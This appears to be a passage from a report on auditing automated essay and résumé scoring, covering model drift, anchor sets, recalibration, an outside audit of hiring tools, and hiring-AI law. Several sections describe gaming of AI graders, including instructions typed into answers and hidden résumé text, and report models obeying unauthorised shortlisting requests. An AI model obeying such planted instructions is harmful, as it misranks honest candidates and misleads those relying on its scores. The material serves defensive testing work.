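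Routine checks may also sample too few essays to catch a rare trick. If one essay in a thousand uses the trick, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance (0.999^500) of including no examples. A sample would need about 3,000 essays for a 95% chance of including at least one, and the person rereading it would still have to recognise the trick.

### Complaints come from one side

People rarely complain about scores that are too high, so appeal records can mislead. Suppose an engine scores 1,000 people two points too low and another 1,000 two points too high. If 5% of the first group appeal and nobody in the second does, the programme receives 50 justified complaints, all about low scores. Staff reviewing those complaints could conclude that the engine is too harsh, even though its average error is zero.

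If the developers respond to complaints by making the engine more generous, complaints will fall even though more candidates now have marks they don't deserve. A model update that raised everybody's score would also reduce complaints, so programme staff who used complaints to detect drift would mistake it for an improvement.

A university may not notice that it admitted a student on an inflated score. It may attribute the student's weak English to nerves in seminars.

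### What fresh human scores would reveal

Some of these failures are easy to find. Large model updates, for example, usually change QWK as well as severity. Sunkavalli estimates that a programme comparing QWK before and after the update from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have detected the change 77% of the time with 20 human-scored essays and 93% with 50.

Regular human scoring would also show that e-rater scores AI-written essays too high, by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points for most of the language models ETS tested. If e-rater is accurate on other essays and the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the average difference between e-rater and human scores would exceed the customary limit of 0.15 once AI had written between a fifth and a third of the essays. Checking the largest disagreements could reveal the problem sooner.

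These failures go unnoticed mainly because nobody collects new, independent human scores, or because people collect them but report only an average. Routine checks miss the worthless essays with top marks in the earlier example for the same reasons, as well as a model that scores too harshly but correlates well with human scores.

Other failures don't lower the agreement between human and machine scores, even when people reread every response. For example, if developers retrain an engine on scores from people who have gradually become harsher, the engine becomes harsher too, and its scores still match theirs.

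The cases hardest to detect are responses that contain no evidence of how the candidate produced them. A template a tutor wrote for one student may look like ordinary competent prose, and a false claim on a résumé reads just like a true one. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues generated about 15,800 answers to imitate students who didn't know the diagnosis. Three of these matched real, correct answers word for word, so no human or machine scorer could have distinguished them from the real ones.

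## Independent checks and what each can detect

An independent check doesn't rely on a scoring model's developers for its material, its judgements or permission to report the results. How independent a check is depends on who chose the responses, who scored them, who sees the results and who may publish them.

By these criteria, Texas's check on its engine in spring 2024 was partly independent. People reread a random sample of responses and couldn't see the engine's scores, but the contractor that supplied the engine also evaluated the results. Pearson's check of its template detectors was less independent, because Pearson's staff overruled both raters on the 16 disputed essays and the company decided what to publish.

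A check doesn't always need outsiders. An exam board can test for itself whether another company's language model has changed.

### Anchor sets

An anchor set is a fixed set of responses that a programme scores again at intervals to see whether the scorer has changed. The procedure has five steps:

1. The programme chooses essays that cover the whole range of scores, and keeps them secret and out of any training data.
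2. Trained people score each essay independently and settle their disagreements.
3. The current model scores the essays, several times each if its scores vary between runs. The programme saves the scores with the model version, prompt and settings.
4. The model scores the same essays again at regular intervals. Any new version scores them before it goes live.
5. For each essay, someone subtracts the old score from the new one, then looks at the average difference and at whether the essays are still in roughly the same order.

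The human scores show which version is closer to the intended standard. A programme doesn't need them if it is only checking whether the model has changed.

Anchor sets can be small because each essay serves as its own comparison. Suppose the score differences between two versions have a standard deviation of s. The average difference over n essays then has a standard error of s ÷ √n. To limit false alarms to 5%, the programme reacts only if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To catch a real shift 80% of the time, that shift must be a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the limit. Solving for n gives:

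n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ shift²

For a shift of 133 points and a standard deviation of 100, the formula gives 7.84 × 10,000 ÷ 17,689 = 4.4, which rounds up to 5 essays. For a shift of 19 points and a standard deviation of 50, it gives about 54. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when the set is very small, because the programme must estimate s from the same few essays, so seven would be safer than five.

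Sunkavalli tested this kind of check on five updates to hosted language models, averaging three runs for each score. With 20 essays, the check had at least an 86% chance of catching each of the four larger shifts, and it raised false alarms 4% to 6% of the time. The smallest shift was 19 points, between two versions of Claude Opus, and by the formula a check with 20 essays would catch it only about 40% of the time. With 100 essays, the check caught it 99% of the time.

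The model accounts for very little of the cost. Requests in Sunkavalli's study averaged about 0.4 cents each, so scoring 20 essays three times would cost about 25 cents.

Twenty essays are too few to show whether a new version ranks candidates differently. If the old and new scores correlate at 0.8 on 20 essays, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92. A programme concerned about ranking needs a larger set. It should also check the spread of scores, because the newer Mistral model's average was unremarkable even though it gave 93% of proposals the same score.

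### Choosing the anchors fairly

The choice of which essays to rescore can create the appearance of drift. Suppose an exam awards only a 1 or a 2, and 80% of essays receive a 1. Because scoring is slightly random, when all the essays are scored again, 10% of those with a 1 move up and 40% of those with a 2 move down. Each group is 8% of all essays, so the average stays the same.

Now suppose the programme picks 50 essays that received a 1 and 50 that received a 2 to cover both scores equally. On rescoring, 5 move up and 20 move down. The average falls by 0.15 and the scorer seems to have become harsher, although nothing has changed.

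Donoghue and Sgammato show that the usual statistical test makes this mistake. Their remedy requires some essays to have been scored twice on the first occasion. Among essays with the same first score, the programme compares the new scores with the original second scores, which contain the same random movement. In their simulations, only this method worked properly. A programme comparing two versions of a model can also avoid the mistake by choosing essays by their human scores and having both versions score them afresh.

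Developers can also use an anchor set to monitor human scorers. Casabianca and colleagues suggest mixing responses with agreed scores into the scorers' ordinary work to track their accuracy. Before retraining an engine on these scorers' work, developers can use essays from the first year to check whether the scorers have become harsher.

A fixed set of anchor essays can't reveal new gaming or data shift, because the essays never change. If candidates start using a new template, an unchanged engine will still give the anchor essays their old scores. A set from 2021 contains no essays polished by ChatGPT. The programme can add recent essays, but it has no earlier scores for them, so it also has to keep the old essays.

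### Blind rescoring of new responses

Human scorers have to read recent responses to find out what has changed in candidates' writing. The programme should choose these responses at random from all responses, including those the engine flagged or gave an automatic zero. The scorers should not see the engine's score or its reason for flagging a response.

This takes many more essays than an anchor set, because people and models disagree about individual essays for many reasons. In Sunkavalli's study, a model's score typically differed from the human score by about 160 points even after the average difference had been removed. Suppose a programme wants to know whether the average gap between model and human scores has changed since last year. It needs a different sample for each year, which doubles the variance:

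n = 2 × 7.84 × 160² ÷ shift²

Detecting a 133-point change would take about 23 human-scored essays a year, and a 19-point change about 1,100. Texas's estimate of the extra cost of scoring everything by hand works out to very roughly $2 to $3 for each of the 7 million or so responses that only the engine scored in spring 2024. At that rate, 1,100 readings would cost perhaps $3,000, which is a small sum for a state exam but a lot for a single university course.

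Blind rescoring would catch inflated scores for AI-written essays, which an anchor set of older essays would miss. Like the routine human checks, it is much less likely to detect templates that readers don't recognise. Someone also has to look at the largest disagreements as well as the average.

### Attack tests before release

Before each release, the programme can apply known tricks to a sample of real responses and measure how much the scores rise, as Higgins and Heilman proposed. If it waits for gaming to appear in live responses, some candidates will already have benefited. The tricks should include padding, words from the question, published templates and instructions to the grader, alone and combined. The model should also score the unaltered responses, to show how many honest candidates a new defence would harm.

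If a trick fails on all n responses in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, or about 3% for 100 responses and 0.3% for 1,000.

The programme should also test whether worse work gets a lower score. Roy and colleagues did this with résumés by removing qualifications that the job required. When they removed three from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. Yet the model shortlisted the weakened résumé every time they asked for a yes or no. An employer that tested only the scores would have thought the screener worked.

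Order also affected which résumé the models chose. When Roy and colleagues showed four models a stronger and a weaker résumé, all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two chose it less than half the time when it came first.

A model that refuses every unusual request would score perfectly on an attack test but be useless to an employer whose managers can make exceptions. Roy and colleagues therefore tested permitted requests as well as forbidden ones. Without rules about who could change a decision, the models followed 65% of unauthorised requests from inside the company to shortlist a candidate. Adding rules cut this to 6%, and also marking the user's text cut it to about 1%. With both in place, the models still followed requests from authorised users much more often than from unauthorised ones.

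Roy and colleagues warn that any change to the model, prompt, screening rules or permissions can invalidate an earlier result, so the tests need repeating after each change. They also note that they tested a specified set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can adapt. A programme can partly address this by inviting outsiders to invent new tricks, as ETS did with e-rater in 2001, and by adding every trick found in live responses to the next test.

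### What recalibration can repair

When a check shows that a model is too harsh, the programme can recalibrate it by adjusting its scores to match a sample of human ones. The simplest way is to calculate how far the model's scores fall below the human scores on average in the sample, then add that amount to every model score.

Sunkavalli tried this on Brazilian practice essays with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, using samples of 100 human-scored essays. The table gives the typical error, averaged over all twelve models, and the wrong pass/fail decisions made by Nova Lite, one of the harshest scorers.

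| Adjustment | Typical error, all models | Nova Lite: essays wrongly failed | Nova Lite: essays wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
| Subtract the average difference | 160 points | 10% | 16% |
| Fit a straight line | 154 points | 10% | 16% |
| Match the whole distribution of scores | 178 points | 14% | 14% |

Subtracting the average difference cut wrongful fails from 56% to 10% of all essays. But it raised the scores of all essays, including those that deserved to fail, so wrongful passes went up. In total, 26% of essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

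The remaining errors come from the model's disagreement with people about individual essays. Nova Lite's typical error before recalibration was 216 points. The average difference and the remaining error add as squares, so removing an average difference of 148 points leaves √(216² − 148²), or about 157. More human scores wouldn't help much. Recalibrating with 10 human-scored essays cut the typical error, averaged over all the models, to 167 points, and using 100 cut it only to 160.

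Recalibration worked much better for comparing whole cohorts across an update. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, and recalibrating each version on 100 essays brought the average difference between them to almost zero. A single correction would usually be within 13 points of the right value. The exact error rates are less certain than the overall pattern, because Sunkavalli added these tests after registering the study's plan and the human reference is weak.

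The correction also applies only to the rubric it was calibrated for, so a programme that changes its rubric has to recalibrate. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall score instead of five separate ones, some models became harsher, by as much as 0.79 of a standard deviation, while others became more generous.

Gaming makes recalibration unfair. If a tenth of candidates gain 2 points from a trick, the average score is 0.2 points too high. Subtracting 0.2 from everyone corrects the average, but it penalises the honest candidates and leaves the others with 1.8 points they don't deserve.

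### An outside audit of two hiring tools

Outsiders can test a scoring model without its developer's help if they can buy access. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predicted job applicants' personalities from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Employers could use the results to rank applicants. The audit ran for nearly ten months from November 2020 and cost about $3,000 in subscriptions.

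The researchers collected résumés and profiles from 94 graduate students at New York University. They tested whether a tool gave the same person similar scores when something irrelevant to the job changed, because a tool that fails this test can't be measuring personality accurately. They didn't try to establish anyone's true personality. They measured the stability of scores by correlation, with 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals.

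| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; same résumé about a month later | Identical scores | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Résumé's file format | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Link to the LinkedIn profile added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| LinkedIn profile scored again after 7 to 10 months | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

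Each range covers the personality traits. The Humantic AI figures comparing profiles with résumés come from only 27 people, whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn.

The file format result is the clearest, because a PDF and a plain-text copy contain the same words. Two people's scores for "steadiness" on Crystal roughly doubled when they used a PDF instead of plain text, and two other people's roughly halved. Crystal's median score for each trait hardly changed, so comparing averages would not have revealed the problem. The last row is harder to interpret, because the students may have updated their profiles during those months, or the companies may have updated their models.

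Testing could change the results. When Humantic AI received a résumé containing an email address and a LinkedIn link, it connected the two permanently and then gave the same scores to any document with that address. The researchers had to remove such details from the résumés. They also changed the linked profile's score by submitting a résumé that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. Rhea and colleagues declined in order to stay independent, which meant giving up possible access to the model and its training data. They had no reason to think the company changed its product in response, but couldn't rule that out.

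The audit covered a narrow group of students and didn't examine the final "match scores" or anyone's performance at work. The products may have changed since. But the audit was fully independent by the criteria above, and it found faults that an employer who sees one score per applicant couldn't detect.

One person can run a simpler outside test. Rhea and colleagues describe how Hilke Schellmann, a journalist and member of the audit team, tried an automated phone interview. The software scored her English competency even when she spoke only German or Chinese.

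### Access on the developer's terms

Audits are harder when a company controls access. Perelman writes that ETS used to let him test e-rater but later required him to sign an agreement first. The agreement allowed ETS to review every presentation and publication based on the research and make him remove all references to the company or its product.

Perelman objected in The Washington Post, and ETS replied. He gives only a hostile paraphrase of the reply, in which ETS denies censoring him and says it merely wants to stop him publishing things it doesn't like, so his account is a poor guide to the company's actual reasons. A testing company could reasonably want to keep details of its engine from coaching schools, which might justify reviewing a paper before publication. Removing the company's name is harder to defend, because a finding about an unnamed engine doesn't help the universities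 that rely on it.

Perelman got around the restriction by using a paid practice site for his BABEL essays, but the site gave him no information about how the engine was built or how it handled real candidates' essays.

### What the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that an employer must choose an independent auditor to check such a tool for bias every year. According to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), the employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The law took effect on 1 January 2023 (Mobley and Flanagan, *New York City set to enforce AI law*, 2023), and the city began enforcing it on 5 July that year.

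The audit compares how often a tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It doesn't test for gaming or drift. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.8. If a new version selects only 25% and 20%, the ratio is still 0.8. If equal shares of both groups hide text in their résumés, the ratio won't reveal that either. The audit would detect drift only if the drift affected some groups more than others.

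In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's agency had found one. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

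The European Union's AI Act formally requires more. It classes many systems used in recruitment and education as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime and to resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate their output. *EU AI Act · Article 72* requires providers to monitor these systems once they are in use by collecting data on their real-world performance and using it to manage risks.

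These duties cover drift and should also cover instructions hidden in an answer or a résumé. It is less clear whether they cover padded essays or memorised templates, since neither exploits a security weakness in the ordinary sense. The provider monitors its own system, so the Act doesn't guarantee an independent check. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers no longer have to follow an official template for their monitoring plans.

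None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for hiring and education from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by that date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. An exam company that replaces the language model inside an old engine in 2028 would therefore need to know whether the replacement counts as a significant change.

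### Matching checks to failures

The table compares four checks. "Outside audit" means a test by people who can buy scores but can't see live responses.

| Failure | Anchor set | Blind rescoring of new responses | Attack test | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version is harsher | Yes | Large shifts; small ones need over 1,000 essays a year | No | Yes, if auditors kept earlier scores |
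| Human scorers become harsher | Yes, if people rescore the set | No | No | No |
| Engine overrates AI-polished writing | No | Yes | Only if testers include such essays | Yes, if auditors have human scores |
| Padding and keywords | No | Often, unless readers also reward them | Yes | Yes |
| New memorised template | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Instruction typed into an answer | No | Yes, if the sample includes one | Known types | Known types |
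| Text hidden in a résumé | No | Only if readers compare the page with the extracted text | Known hiding places | Known hiding places |
| Brief technical fault | Only if a run coincides with it | Yes, if someone reads the largest disagreements | No | Unlikely |
| **Rough cost** | Under $2 per run for 100 essays scored three times, plus any human scoring | $2 to $3 per reading | Little computing, mostly staff time | About $3,000 in fees and ten months' work for two products |
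| **Main gap** | Anything new in candidates' responses | Mistakes that people share with the model | Tricks nobody has thought of | Live responses and the model's internal workings |
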